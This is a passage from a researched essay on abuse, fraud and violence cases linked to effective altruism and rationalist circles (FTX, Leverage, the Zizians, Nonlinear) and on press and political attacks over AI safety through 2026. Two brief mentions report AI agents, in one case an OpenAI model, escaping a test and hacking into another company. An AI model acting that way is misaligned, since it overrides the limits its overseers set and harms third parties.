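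Outsiders can't prove what Dario and Daniela Amodei believe, but they can more easily establish Anthropic's ties to effective altruism. Investors and governments have a fair claim to know who funded the company early on, which causes will receive the founders' pledged shares, and which of the groups that assess AI companies may depend on that money. Anthropic could publish all of this without either of the Amodeis identifying as an effective altruist.

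## Case reports of abuse, fraud and violence in or near the communities

Among cases in or near the communities, critics most often cite the fraud at FTX, psychological harm at Leverage Research, killings that prosecutors attribute to a group called the Zizians, women's reports of sexual harassment, and a dispute over a small charity called Nonlinear. A jury has ruled on the fraud, but the other cases rest on pending charges, journalism and accounts from former members and others who were there.

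### Bankman-Fried and the warnings about him

In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had let his trading firm, Alameda Research, spend billions of dollars that customers had deposited with his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX. A judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024.

Bankman-Fried's fraud at FTX was the case most closely connected to the leaders of effective altruism. MacAskill encouraged Bankman-Fried, when he was a student, to earn a fortune and give it away. Bankman-Fried later worked briefly at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund.

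TIME reported in March 2023 that early Alameda employees had warned MacAskill and other leaders about Bankman-Fried years before the collapse. They thought him untrustworthy and complained about how he managed people and money. FTX did not exist when the first of them left in 2018, so they could not have warned anyone that he was stealing from its customers. Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre, hired a law firm to investigate and said the investigation had found no evidence that anyone at the charity knew of the fraud.

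Professional investors put nearly $2 billion into FTX and also missed the fraud, so missing it does not show that effective altruists are unusually careless. But Sam Bankman-Fried's former colleagues had warned the movement's leaders about him, and most investors had not heard from those colleagues. The leaders should be able to say what they did about the warnings before they helped spend his money.

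Some critics blame the philosophy as well. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a bet with a 51 percent chance of doubling the world and a 49 percent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to take it, and to keep taking it. Each round raises the expected amount of value by 2 percent (0.51 × 2 = 1.02), but the chance that anything is left after ten rounds is

0.51¹⁰ ≈ 0.1 percent

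Many effective altruists think this is a terrible way to make decisions. After FTX collapsed, MacAskill quoted passages from his own books that reject doing harm for the greater good. The bet is good evidence of how Bankman-Fried thought about risk, but it doesn't show why he took the money, and plenty of people with no interest in moral philosophy commit fraud.

### Leverage Research

Leverage was a non-profit that tried to work out a complete theory of human psychology and organised some of the first large gatherings of effective altruists. Zoe Curzi, a former employee, published an account in October 2021 of her time there. She described intense sessions in which colleagues worked on each other's minds, a growing fear of harmful mental influences, and distress that continued after she left. Leverage's director responded with a letter expressing sympathy for people who had bad experiences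 there.

Other people have since confirmed much of Curzi's account. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist who interviewed people from several such groups for Asterisk in 2025, explains how the work went wrong. Researchers drew charts of how a person's goals and beliefs fitted together. They also practised "belief reporting", in which they resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who reported not loving a partner might end the relationship, even if they were only briefly irritated.

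Researchers at Leverage came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many became convinced that the occult was a real way to influence the subconscious, and even deciding who should fetch the groceries meant working around colleagues' beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that used rituals against each other.

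Brennan's interviewees did not put the blame on one person. A trainer who broke someone down in a six-hour session might herself be losing sleep to panic attacks caused by being put through the same kind of session. Some research groups stayed fairly normal to the end, but each group kept its work secret from the others, so the healthier ones could not act as a check on the others.

### The Zizians

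Outsiders named the Zizians after Jack "Ziz" LaSota, whom the authorities describe as the group's leader. VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont* (2026) calls the group an offshoot of the rationalist movement whose members reportedly care about veganism and the dangers of AI. Its relations with the rest of the movement were hostile. A 2019 protest against a CFAR retreat led to charges against LaSota, and according to WHYY's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*, the authorities allege that she faked her death to escape those charges.

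News reports link the group to six deaths.

| Date and place | Who died | The criminal case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, Vallejo, California | A member, shot by a landlord whom she and two others had allegedly attacked | Courts have repeatedly postponed the two survivors' trial. A lawyer for one says his client is not guilty. |
| 31 December 2022, Chester Heights, Pennsylvania | A married couple | Prosecutors charged their daughter with murder in June 2026. She denies it. |
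| 17 January 2025, Vallejo | The same landlord, aged 82 | Prosecutors charged a 22-year-old man with murder. |
| 20 January 2025, Coventry, Vermont | A Border Patrol agent and a member of the group | The driver of the car has pleaded not guilty to murdering the agent. |

Two of the six dead were members, one shot by the landlord and the other by a federal agent. Prosecutors accuse members of killing the other four. In a letter quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the couple's daughter wrote, "My friends and I aren't a murder cult". LaSota's lawyers say that she avoids the word "Zizian" and denies that she and her friends have formed a cult, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

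The two Californian cases are connected. Courthouse News reports that the three tenants were facing eviction in 2022, and that the attack left the landlord with a shattered skull and a sword through his torso. He lived and was due to testify against the two surviving tenants. Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025) reports that prosecutors believe the 22-year-old, a computer scientist trained at Oxford, killed the landlord to stop him from testifying.

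The Pennsylvania prosecutor told reporters, "We don't have a smoking gun", and described a case built from many small pieces. He believes that the daughter was in the house and arranged the killings, but he does not believe she acted alone, and he could not say what the motive was. She has suggested in court filings that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. VTDigger reported that police found two shell casings near the bodies but no gun, which is hard to reconcile with her suggestion unless somebody took the gun away.

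The Vermont case has moved slowly. The U.S. Department of Justice is seeking the death penalty. In July 2026 the driver's lawyers challenged the grounds for the traffic stop, arguing that agents were trying to detain her and her German companion for "alien smuggling" although they knew the companion had a valid visa (Elder-Connors, 2026, *New court filing raises questions about lead-up to fatal shooting*). In September, at the first hearing in more than a year, the judge said she would supervise the exchange of evidence herself and set the next hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*).

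By 2025 prosecutors had not charged LaSota with any of the killings. She faces drug, gun and trespassing charges in Maryland, where police arrested her and two others in February 2025. A court released one of the other two on bail a year later (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026). LaSota also faces a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive. The guns included a .50 calibre rifle, according to *Alaskan Individual Charged with Possessing Firearms and Ammunition as a Fugitive* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Maryland). She has argued that the charge violates her right to bear arms. She will act as her own lawyer, Fenton (2026) reported in November in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*.

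### Sexual harassment

In February 2023, TIME reported that seven women said men in effective altruism had harassed, coerced or assaulted them. A trustee of Effective Ventures then said he was one of the men described, apologised and resigned. A member of the movement's complaints team had known about the incident since 2021. In March 2023, Bloomberg reported on interviews with eight women about harassment and abuse among rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety researchers.

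Most of the women were anonymous and few of the accusations have come before a court, so outsiders cannot judge each one. The admission by the trustee, who helped to govern the movement's main charity, is much firmer evidence. Some rationalists replied to Bloomberg that organisers had already banned several of the worst offenders from events. If so, organisers did act on complaints, but only after the men had harmed people.

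The two articles cannot show how common harassment is. Fifteen women would be a tiny fraction of the women in either community, and far fewer than surveys of ordinary workplaces would suggest, so reporters must have heard about only some of the cases. Surveying members and people in similar jobs with the same questions would be more useful than collecting more stories.

Both articles describe conditions that make abuse easier to commit and harder to report. People often live, work and date within the same small circle, and a man who makes an unwanted advance may also influence who gets a grant or a job. A woman who complains could lose her income, home and friends.

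### Nonlinear

Nonlinear was a small charity that tried to start AI safety projects. Two people who worked for it in 2021 and 2022 said they had lived and travelled with their employers, received very little cash, and become afraid to talk about how they were treated. Ben Pace, who helped to run LessWrong, published their accounts there in September 2023 after months of enquiries. He said he had searched for negative information and had not tried to give a balanced picture. He paid each of the two former workers $5,000.

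Nonlinear had asked him to wait a week while it collected evidence and threatened to sue if he did not, but he published anyway. In December, Nonlinear posted a very long rebuttal with screenshots of messages. The company argued, for example, that free housing, food and travel had made the pay worth far more than the cash, and that colleagues had offered food to an employee who said she had gone hungry while ill.

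Many readers who had believed the first post now doubted it. The blogger TracingWoodgrains argued that Pace had broken basic rules of journalism, and that a week's delay would have done much less harm than a false accusation can. Pace's defenders answered that his sources feared retaliation, and that giving in to a threat to sue would encourage other organisations to make similar threats.

The screenshots were most useful on narrow questions, such as whether somebody had offered food on a particular day. They helped less in judging whether the two employees had felt free to refuse a request, because someone who depends on an employer for housing may send cheerful messages either way. But both sides agreed that the employees had lived with the people they worked for and taken much of their pay in kind. Readers could decide that this was a bad arrangement without settling the disputed claims.

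### Brennan's explanation of the harmful groups

Brennan wanted to know why a community devoted to clear thinking had produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, though some of the groups were harmless. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been associated with such groups, including Leverage, the Zizians and Black Lotus, a camp at the Burning Man festival whose leader is an alleged rapist. Brennan also interviewed people who remembered the community's early years. The sources included Brennan's former partners and the father of their child's best friend. These connections led to unusually frank answers, but may also have made Brennan gentler about the community as a whole.

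The trouble starts when some readers of Yudkowsky's Sequences hope that an authority will remake their thinking and then give them a part in saving humanity. They instead find ordinary people whose best techniques, in Brennan's view, are no better than those in an introductory statistics course and a good therapy workbook. The disappointed may then look for someone who promises more. Many have little money or stable housing, are mentally ill, or are estranged from their families, which makes it harder to leave a group that mistreats them.

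Brennan does not accuse Yudkowsky of wanting such followers. Yudkowsky has kept his distance from attempts to organise the community and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. But people who reject ordinary experts can become more dependent on an unusual one. Jessica Taylor, the former MIRI researcher, told Brennan, "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

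Most of Brennan's interviewees thought the groups' beliefs helped cause the harm, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as an excuse and look for the real cause in threats, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Rationalists admire people who take ideas seriously, by noticing what a belief implies and acting on it, and people with "agency", who pursue their goals even if they have to break rules. Someone with both habits can do a lot of damage when acting on a bad theory.

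According to Brennan, the Zizians believed that people should always escalate when threatened. The idea comes from decision theory. If everybody knows that you never back down, nobody gains by threatening you. But if a fight is 100 times as bad for you as backing down, always fighting is worthwhile only when it prevents more than 99 percent of the threats. The policy also won't deter a landlord or a police officer who has never heard of it.

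Brennan is certain that this belief caused the violence, and points out that the man accused of killing the landlord seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog. The evidence does not support such certainty. Brennan admits that the group has no former members to ask. The tenants were facing eviction, and prosecutors say the landlord was killed because he was a witness. These are familiar motives for violence, even without the belief. The belief may have made violence seem reasonable to people who already had such a motive.

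At Black Lotus, the leader taught that people do everything for hidden selfish reasons. One former member found this more harmful than the sexual misconduct or the pressure to take drugs, and took a long time to trust anyone again. If a follower objected to something the leader had done, he consulted several others. If three said he was wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he would send the fourth to talk to the person who had objected. He also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would do wonders for the world once his depression lifted, and that no sacrifice for him was therefore too large.

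Brennan also asked what people did all day. Members of harmful groups remembered tense conversations about each other's motives, including a ten-hour one about what it meant to eat the last chip. Members of Benton House, an early rationalist group house that helped its residents, remembered learning to drive, getting a first programming job and scrambling thirty eggs in a wok. Even within Leverage, a team developing a cryptocurrency was healthier than those that spent their days examining each other's minds. Brennan concludes that groups stay saner if they have a task at which they can visibly fail and if their members regularly see people outside the group.

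CFAR taught psychology but still avoided the worst harms. Brennan thinks this is because it tested techniques on outside volunteers for about an hour at a time and kept those that seemed to help. But Anna Salamon suspects that CFAR often kept what its instructors and students found convincing. The short sessions and the use of outside volunteers may have mattered more than the testing.

The advice about visible tasks fits Leverage well, but FTX is a strong counterexample. Bankman-Fried's companies had customers, competitors and constantly changing prices, yet they did far more financial damage than all of Brennan's groups together. People with a practical goal can still be dishonest, even if the goal keeps them from believing in demons. Brennan also learned mostly about groups that had gone wrong, but by Brennan's own account the community keeps producing circles that talk endlessly about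 the mind, and most only waste their members' time. Measuring how dangerous such talk is would require counting the harmless circles too.

### How common such cases are

One of Brennan's interviewees suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than anyone else, only "more interestingly dysfunctional". A rough calculation shows how hard it is to test this. Suppose that each member has belonged to the rationalist community for ten years on average, and that Americans commit about 5 killings a year per 100,000 people. If rationalists were as violent as other Americans, 10,000 of them would have committed

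10,000 × 10 × 5 / 100,000 = 5 killings

Members are mostly young men, who kill more often than other people, but also mostly graduates, who kill less often. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that members kill a fifth as often as the average American.

| Assumed number of members | Expected killings at the national rate | At a fifth of that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.2 |
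| 10,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 50,000 | 25 | 5 |

Prosecutors accuse the Zizians of four killings. If all the accusations are true and the Zizians count as rationalists, the community has been anywhere from twenty times as violent as expected to much less violent than average. Because one small circle is accused of all four, the killings are closer to a single case than to four independent events, and nobody can calculate a reliable rate from one case.

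The same problem affects the harmful groups. If Leverage, Black Lotus and the Zizians had about 30 members each, their members made up 0.9 percent of a community of 10,000, or 4.5 percent of a community of 2,000. Either figure might be high or low, because nobody has counted the abusive groups among, say, yoga schools, start-ups or churches that recruit young people far from home. A fair comparison would also have to allow for location, since the San Francisco Bay Area had many intense psychological movements before the rationalists arrived.

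Publicity also distorts the count. Suppose that two movements each contain five abusive groups. Members of the first write openly online, so the public hears about four of its groups, while members of the second keep quiet and the public hears about one. The first movement will look four times as bad, although both have the same number of abusive groups. Journalists also prefer to cover a killing linked to a strange philosophy over one that follows a quarrel about rent.

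People disagree about whether LaSota's circle counts as part of the communities, because it learned its ideas from rationalists but had turned against them. Whichever rule people choose for deciding who counts, they should apply it to achievements as well as crimes. If the communities take credit for useful work on AI by people who only read the blogs, they cannot disown everyone on the fringe who does harm. Critics who count LaSota should also count the thousands of readers who have never hurt anybody.

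### Whether the communities are a cult

"Cult" usually means a group whose leader controls its members' lives, cuts them off from other people and makes it hard to leave. Brennan avoids arguing about definitions by calling the groups "dysfunctional". By the usual definition, "cult" fits Black Lotus fairly well but fits parts of Leverage less well, because the pressure there came from colleagues as much as from its leaders.

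The word "cult" does not fit the communities as a whole. Most members live among outsiders, and anyone can stop reading a blog or giving to charity without asking permission. The communities' leaders disagree in public about whether to build AI at all. Torres is therefore wrong to call effective altruism a cult, although some people in it have had experiences that fit the word. This defence is weakest for someone whose job, home, friends and sense of purpose all come from the community. That person may find it very hard to leave, even if no leader planned it that way.

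### What the cases bear on

Fear of AI may have contributed to some of the harm. One of Brennan's interviewees, who was familiar with the Zizians, said that believing so much was at stake made small things feel enormous. If you believe humanity's survival depends on your work, procrastinating seems catastrophic, and almost any treatment for it seems worth trying. True warnings can have this effect as well as false ones, so these cases are a reason to take care of frightened people, but they don't show whether AI is dangerous.

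The cases are much more relevant to whether the communities' leaders should be trusted with money and power. In the FTX case, the communities' leaders had heard warnings about a donor and still relied on him. The movement's own complaints team knew about an incident involving the trustee for well over a year while he remained on the board. These are failures by institutions, not by obscure people at the edge. It is fair to ask anyone who wants effective altruists to run a large foundation or an AI company what would happen differently next time.

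Effective Ventures agreed to pay about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate, replaced much of its leadership and began turning its projects into separate organisations. A small group of effective altruists studied reforms such as stronger protection for whistle-blowers and clearer rules on conflicts of interest. CFAR published an account of its mistakes in handling complaints about the leader of Black Lotus.

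Members have criticised these steps as too little. In 2024 Rob Bensinger of MIRI asked why nobody had broadly investigated how the movement came to trust Bankman-Fried. The law firm had looked mainly at Effective Ventures, which published only a summary of the findings. The summary includes a finding on whether people there knew of the fraud, but no explanation of why the earlier warnings had so little effect.

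Brennan's proposals are mostly for individuals. Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have friends who are not rationalists, and to distrust any long chain of reasoning that ends in hurting someone. They ask the community to be honest with newcomers about how few of them will get jobs in AI safety, and to stay friends with people who are drifting into a bad group, since attacking the group only makes them defend it. They also suggest "ethical injunctions", rules against acts such as murder that hold even when someone has an excellent argument for breaking them.

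The first of these rules would have helped people at Leverage and Nonlinear. Bankman-Fried's customers needed a different protection, such as an independent board at FTX with the power to inspect its accounts. The movement also needed somebody who could turn down his money.

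## Attacks and replies in politics and the press

Most people learn about the rationalists and effective altruists from journalists and politicians, who rarely mention surveys or forecasting scores. In 2021 the public argument was about a newspaper profile, in 2023 about advisers in Congress, and in 2026 about a campaign by the Trump administration. Each time, both sides mixed criticism of arguments with attacks on the people who made them.

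### The New York Times and Slate Star Codex

In 2020 Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the New York Times, began work on an article about Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex. Alexander wrote under his first and middle names, and Metz told him the paper would print his surname. Alexander, a psychiatrist, objected that patients who could read his daily thoughts would have too personal a relationship with him. In June he deleted the blog and posted a protest, which by his count 513,000 people read. Metz later wrote that he woke the next morning to a torrent of abuse, and that readers of the blog had shared his address and phone number.

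Alexander left his job, published his own name and started a new blog in January 2021. Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out three weeks later. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and described Murray as an author who had suggested that race and IQ are connected. In the next sentence he said that another post mentioned Murray's belief that Black people are genetically less intelligent than white people.

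Metz's two sentences are both true, but they amount to guilt by association, because someone who reads only them will assume that Alexander and Murray agree about race. Alexander pointed out in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the first post was about poverty. He had agreed with Murray that a 55-year-old truck driver in Kentucky is unlikely to become a programmer, and that a basic income would help the driver more.

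Matthew Yglesias, who writes the newsletter Slow Boring, summarised the whole article as a bad syllogism. Influential people in Silicon Valley read the blog, the blog contains views on race and gender that progressives dislike, and therefore Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. The conclusion does not follow, since people often read things they disagree with. Yglesias also found the Murray sentence an odd choice, because Alexander had written other things about race that really were controversial. In one post Alexander imagined that a Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter with five million participants had permanently stopped the police from harming unarmed Black people. He assumed that this would save 100 lives a year for 20 years:

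100 × 20 / 5,000,000 = 1/2,500 of a life per participant

Alexander calculated that the protesters' bus fares, if given to the Against Malaria Foundation, could have saved ten times as many Black lives as the protests did. The calculation counts only deaths and leaves out the protesters' other aims, such as fair treatment by the police. Metz could have quoted it and let readers judge Alexander by his own words. A private email that leaked around the same time was also better evidence than the Murray sentence. In it, Alexander said he found things of value in neoreactionary writing, which rejects democracy and which he had criticised at great length in public.

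In a March 2024 interview, *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*, ZMD put the charge of guilt by association to Metz. Metz answered that what he wrote was true, and that Alexander and others in the community often danced around the subject of race and intelligence. A reporter may fairly investigate that, but doing so doesn't excuse using a post about basic income as evidence.

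Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, read Metz as arguing that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He accepted this in a limited sense, because some people who learn to think for themselves will think bad things. Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a rationalist, had told Metz how he might check the idea, for instance by looking at the blog's annual reader survey or at traffic to right-wing websites. In his article, Metz described this as a demand that he "somehow prove statistically which side was right", which makes a practical suggestion sound foolish.

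The survey would have helped, though a single year's answers show only what readers believe now. If, for example, 6 percent of them hold far-right views but 8 percent did when they started reading, the blog may have been leading people out of the far right. Noah Smith, on his blog Noahpinion, thought that Metz's conclusions about the readers were unwarranted and fed a mistaken belief that Silicon Valley is full of right-wingers. The 2025 survey supports him about the readers, most of whom sided with the Democrats.

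Alexander's reply was weakest on motive. He said that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest, citing people "in the know" who had warned him to expect it. Spiers, in *My New Band Is*, called this a fantasy that only a very small circle could believe. She wrote that a reporter is usually working on half a dozen other stories and isn't preoccupied with getting back at a blogger. In 17 years as a journalist, she had only once seen an editor ask for a deliberately negative piece, for an item of celebrity gossip. When Jared Kushner owned the New York Observer and wanted her to run "hit pieces", she refused. Her experience is good evidence about newsrooms in general, but the blog's supporters had abused Metz over this story about eight months before it came out, which could give anyone a grudge.

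Scholar's Stage's *The Framers and the Framed* also rejects the theory that the article was a hit job, but agrees with Alexander that it misrepresented him. Its explanation is that journalists have to fit a large subject into a small space and tend to use a story they already have in mind. A former Times editor recalled that staff sometimes had to plan the "narrative" for their subjects a year in advance. Nobody has shown that this happened to Metz, but the Murray sentence is misleading whatever his reason for writing it.

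The same essay lists seven questions that people were treating as one, among them whether Metz should have printed the surname and whether his article was fair. Metz argued for printing it on the grounds that Alexander had become influential and that finding the name took less than five minutes. But the Times had let a host of a left-wing podcast keep his pseudonym in a profile that same year, and Metz could have criticised everything on the blog without printing the surname. Alexander's patients had a better claim than anyone to know it, since they might want to know what their psychiatrist wrote in the evenings, but they were also the people he most wanted to keep from finding out.

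### Politico and the fellows in Washington

In October 2023 the Politico reporter Brendan Bordelon wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI advisers, known as fellows, in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks. Each of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation had a fellow working on AI or a related issue. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license AI developers, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI.

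Lazzaro (2023) wrote in the Fortune article *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence". The fellowship arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work for the government. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, answered that a separate organisation, Horizon, ran the fellowship. According to The New American, a conservative magazine, he dismissed the idea that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows.

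Legal separation does not answer the whole charge, because an organisation that hopes for another grant has reason to keep its funder happy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy. That is a small sum for Washington, about 4 percent of what five big technology companies spent on lobbying in 2022, which Lazzaro puts at nearly $69 million. But an adviser who helps to draft a bill may achieve more than an outside lobbyist.

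Bordelon established who paid the fellows, but not what influence they had. A senator who already worries about AI is more likely to take on an adviser who worries about it, so the two will agree even if the adviser has no influence. Showing influence would require finding proposals that a senator adopted or dropped on a fellow's advice. The charge of secrecy is easier to settle, since it depends on whether the senators and the public could find out who was paying.

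Critics also said the advice served the companies. The AI researcher Deborah Raji argued that only a few firms could meet the licensing conditions, so licensing would entrench firms with ties to Open Philanthropy. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic in particular and spare smaller rivals.

Levine and Raji may each be right about different companies. OpenAI's revenue was running at about $1.3 billion a year at the time. If a licence had cost $13 million a year, OpenAI would have spent 1 percent of its revenue on it, while many start-ups could not have paid. If only developers of the most powerful models needed a licence, a start-up would pay nothing until it tried to catch up with OpenAI. Levine's rules would therefore not burden small companies that stayed small, but Raji's complaint would apply to those that wanted to compete.

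The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian mocked the worry about long-term risk as "Terminator, blah blah blah", then asked what it was based on and how likely it was to come true. Effective altruists who discussed the article resented the mockery and said that a few minutes of searching would have led Bordelon to many posts on those questions. Such posts show that the movement had considered the questions, but not that it had answered them. Others in the discussion thought it was reasonable to bring up the foundation's ties to AI companies.

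### The campaign of September 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to help slow the automation of AI research. On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced in a thread on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The thread had 173 million views by 25 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk also called for slower development.

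The administration answered within days. A Pentagon account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and the White House shared the post. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) describes a second post, from 16 September, with a picture of President Trump raising his fist over the Pentagon and the words "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". As Scribner reports, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "The whole thing is a hoax." In *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reported for Semafor that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy.

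Besides using slogans, officials argued that regulation would let China overtake the United States. According to Forlini, they also feared that a slowdown would bring down the stock market. Both concerns are reasonable to weigh against the danger, and their strength does not depend on effective altruism.

For *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, Curi and Caputo (2026) obtained a memo by a political adviser to Trump that was circulating in the White House. According to the memo, effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families". The adviser names Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela among the movement's builders and calls their connections "The Anthropic knot". The adviser also brings up abortion, veganism and Sam Bankman-Fried, but does not link Amodei or Bankman-Fried to either issue.

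Amodei has family and financial ties to effective altruism, but he did not found it. Curi and Caputo's sources say that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics. Months earlier, White House officials had advised against a meeting with the president because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird".

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who had no wish to help Trump. A Democratic donor told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are crazy and dangerous, and that what they say about AI safety is "bullshit". The remark had little substance, and the donor's investment in an AI company is a further reason to discount it.

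Josh Marshall, the editor of Talking Points Memo, was more careful. He had read that Coxon spent his formative years among London's rationalists, and it gave him "a lot of pause" that so many people who fear AI come from a world whose ideas he finds absurd. But he also wrote that "we can't go from ERL is absurd to AI is fine", using "ERL" for effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism. Coxon's background is a good reason not to count him as a wholly independent witness, but he had also worked at Anthropic, and what he saw there does not depend on his background.

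Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, tells a parable in which the government ignores aviation experts when it regulates drones and instead pays young bloggers to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones into people. Meanwhile, real drones keep falling on shoppers and hitting airliners. Greenwood argues that Americans are worried about jobs, data centres, scams and violence, while the best-funded safety experts prefer to talk about extinction. This raises a fair question about priorities. But the parable, like Yudkowsky's dragons, assumes what it needs to prove, in this case that the danger from advanced AI is as far-fetched as dogs growing thumbs. Yet AI agents had broken out of a test and into another company two months earlier.

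### Johnston's count and Wang's investigation

Each side also accused the other of running a hidden campaign. Johnston (2026) published an analysis, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, in the newsletter Model Republic on 25 September. With the help of AI tools, he searched X by keyword, collected more than 10,000 posts and identified dozens of accounts attacking people who warn about AI. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack, including that effective altruism is a "doomer cult", that AI safety belongs to the "woke left", and that existing liability law makes new regulation unnecessary. Most of these arguments were old, but use of each one spiked right after Coxon resigned.

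Johnston found that many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House or the AI industry. They included the political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which funds some of this advocacy. He also found heavy posting by people with no known ties to the industry, and by a few on the left who think fear of AI is marketing. He granted that AI safety groups are well funded and deserve scepticism too, and concluded that the accusation applied as much to the accusers as to their targets.

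His method can show that industry-linked accounts were prominent in the backlash, but not that they were behind it as a whole. He chose accounts because they were pushing the narrative, so he could not measure how many other people came to the same opinion on their own. Suppose that 1,000 accounts attacked effective altruism that month, and that 50 with industry ties posted 100 times each while the other 950 posted five times each. The 50 would have written just over half of the posts but made up only 5% of the accounts.

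| | Accounts | Posts | Share of accounts | Share of posts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry ties | 50 | 5,000 | 5% | 51% |
| No industry ties | 950 | 4,750 | 95% | 49% |

Somebody who studied the busiest accounts would see an industry campaign, and somebody who counted people would see a popular mood.

The spikes are even weaker evidence of coordination. If the critics had planned their attacks together, posts would almost certainly have jumped after Coxon's thread. But they would very probably have jumped anyway, because everyone posts about the news. With chances of 95 and 90 percent, a reader who began with an open mind should move from 50 percent to only

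0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51 percent

Shared instructions, payments or identical wording would be much stronger evidence of coordination. Johnston suspected that somebody had planted some of the tabloid stories, but he offered no evidence. He also plainly sympathizes with the people under attack, and the AI tools and keyword searches may have missed posts or misread jokes. Someone could test for bias by running the same searches on accounts that support regulation, which must also have been very busy that week.

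Wang made the opposite accusation in the Stanford Review on 29 October. He wrote that effective altruists had made a premeditated effort to exploit the OpenAI break-in, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. He starts with the timing. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of another AI bill. Both men had received donations connected with Anthropic. The employees' letter followed on 28 July, with 1,300 signatures by Wang's count.

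Wang traced the connections of two non-profits that had helped to organise the letter, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI. Page Hedley of Guidelight has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an effective-altruist conference in 2016, and was later a director of Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Hedley's colleague Steven Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute and in April had given money to a political committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group.

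Hedley's ties to effective altruism are well documented, and people deciding how much to trust Guidelight may want to know about them. Other links are weak. Anyone can open an account on the EA Forum, and some of the movement's harshest critics have posted there. The Roots of Progress Institute promotes technological progress, so a link to it is poor evidence of a plot against that progress. The letter listed the two non-profits that had helped with it, so their help was not hidden.

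"Premeditated" is the hardest part of the charge to support. No one could have planned a response to the break-in before learning of it, although people who wanted regulation may well have been waiting for an opportunity. Gathering 1,300 signatures from competing companies within a week suggests that either someone had prepared or many employees were already alarmed. A draft of the letter from early July would help show which, but Wang's evidence covers only jobs, donations and forum accounts. It is also normal for a politician to introduce a bill two days after an alarming event.

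Johnston and Wang both rely on chains of acquaintance, which are easy to find in a small industry. If everybody in it knows 150 others, then each person is within two steps of as many as

150 × 150 = 22,500 people

That is far more than the number of people who work on AI safety. Alexander had made the same complaint about the Times, which connected him to Peter Thiel. He admitted the connection existed, since he had a friend who knew Thiel and he had once exchanged about two sentences with him at a party.

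### Sorting the statements

Eight statements from these disputes illustrate the distinctions between kinds of criticism. They are not a random sample, so they cannot show which side argues worse.

| Statement | Kind | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lieu: the danger is "no longer theoretical", because an OpenAI model escaped its test and hacked a company | Substantive | People can check whether this happened and argue about what it implies. |
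| Sacks: safety groups want rules that would handicap the United States against its competitors | Substantive | What a rule costs does not depend on who proposed it. |
| Marshall: it gives him pause that so many people who fear AI belong to these movements | Relevant to trust only | It is a reason to give their word less weight, and he says that it does not make AI safe. |
| Johnston: the accusation of running a campaign also fits the accusers | Relevant to trust only | Both sides could be running campaigns, and either could still be right about AI. |
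| Michael: the push for AI safety comes from a "pretty dystopian" ideology | Ad hominem | He judges a claim by where it came from. |
| Trump: fear of AI is a "hoax" | Ad hominem | He accuses people of lying and offers no evidence that they are. |
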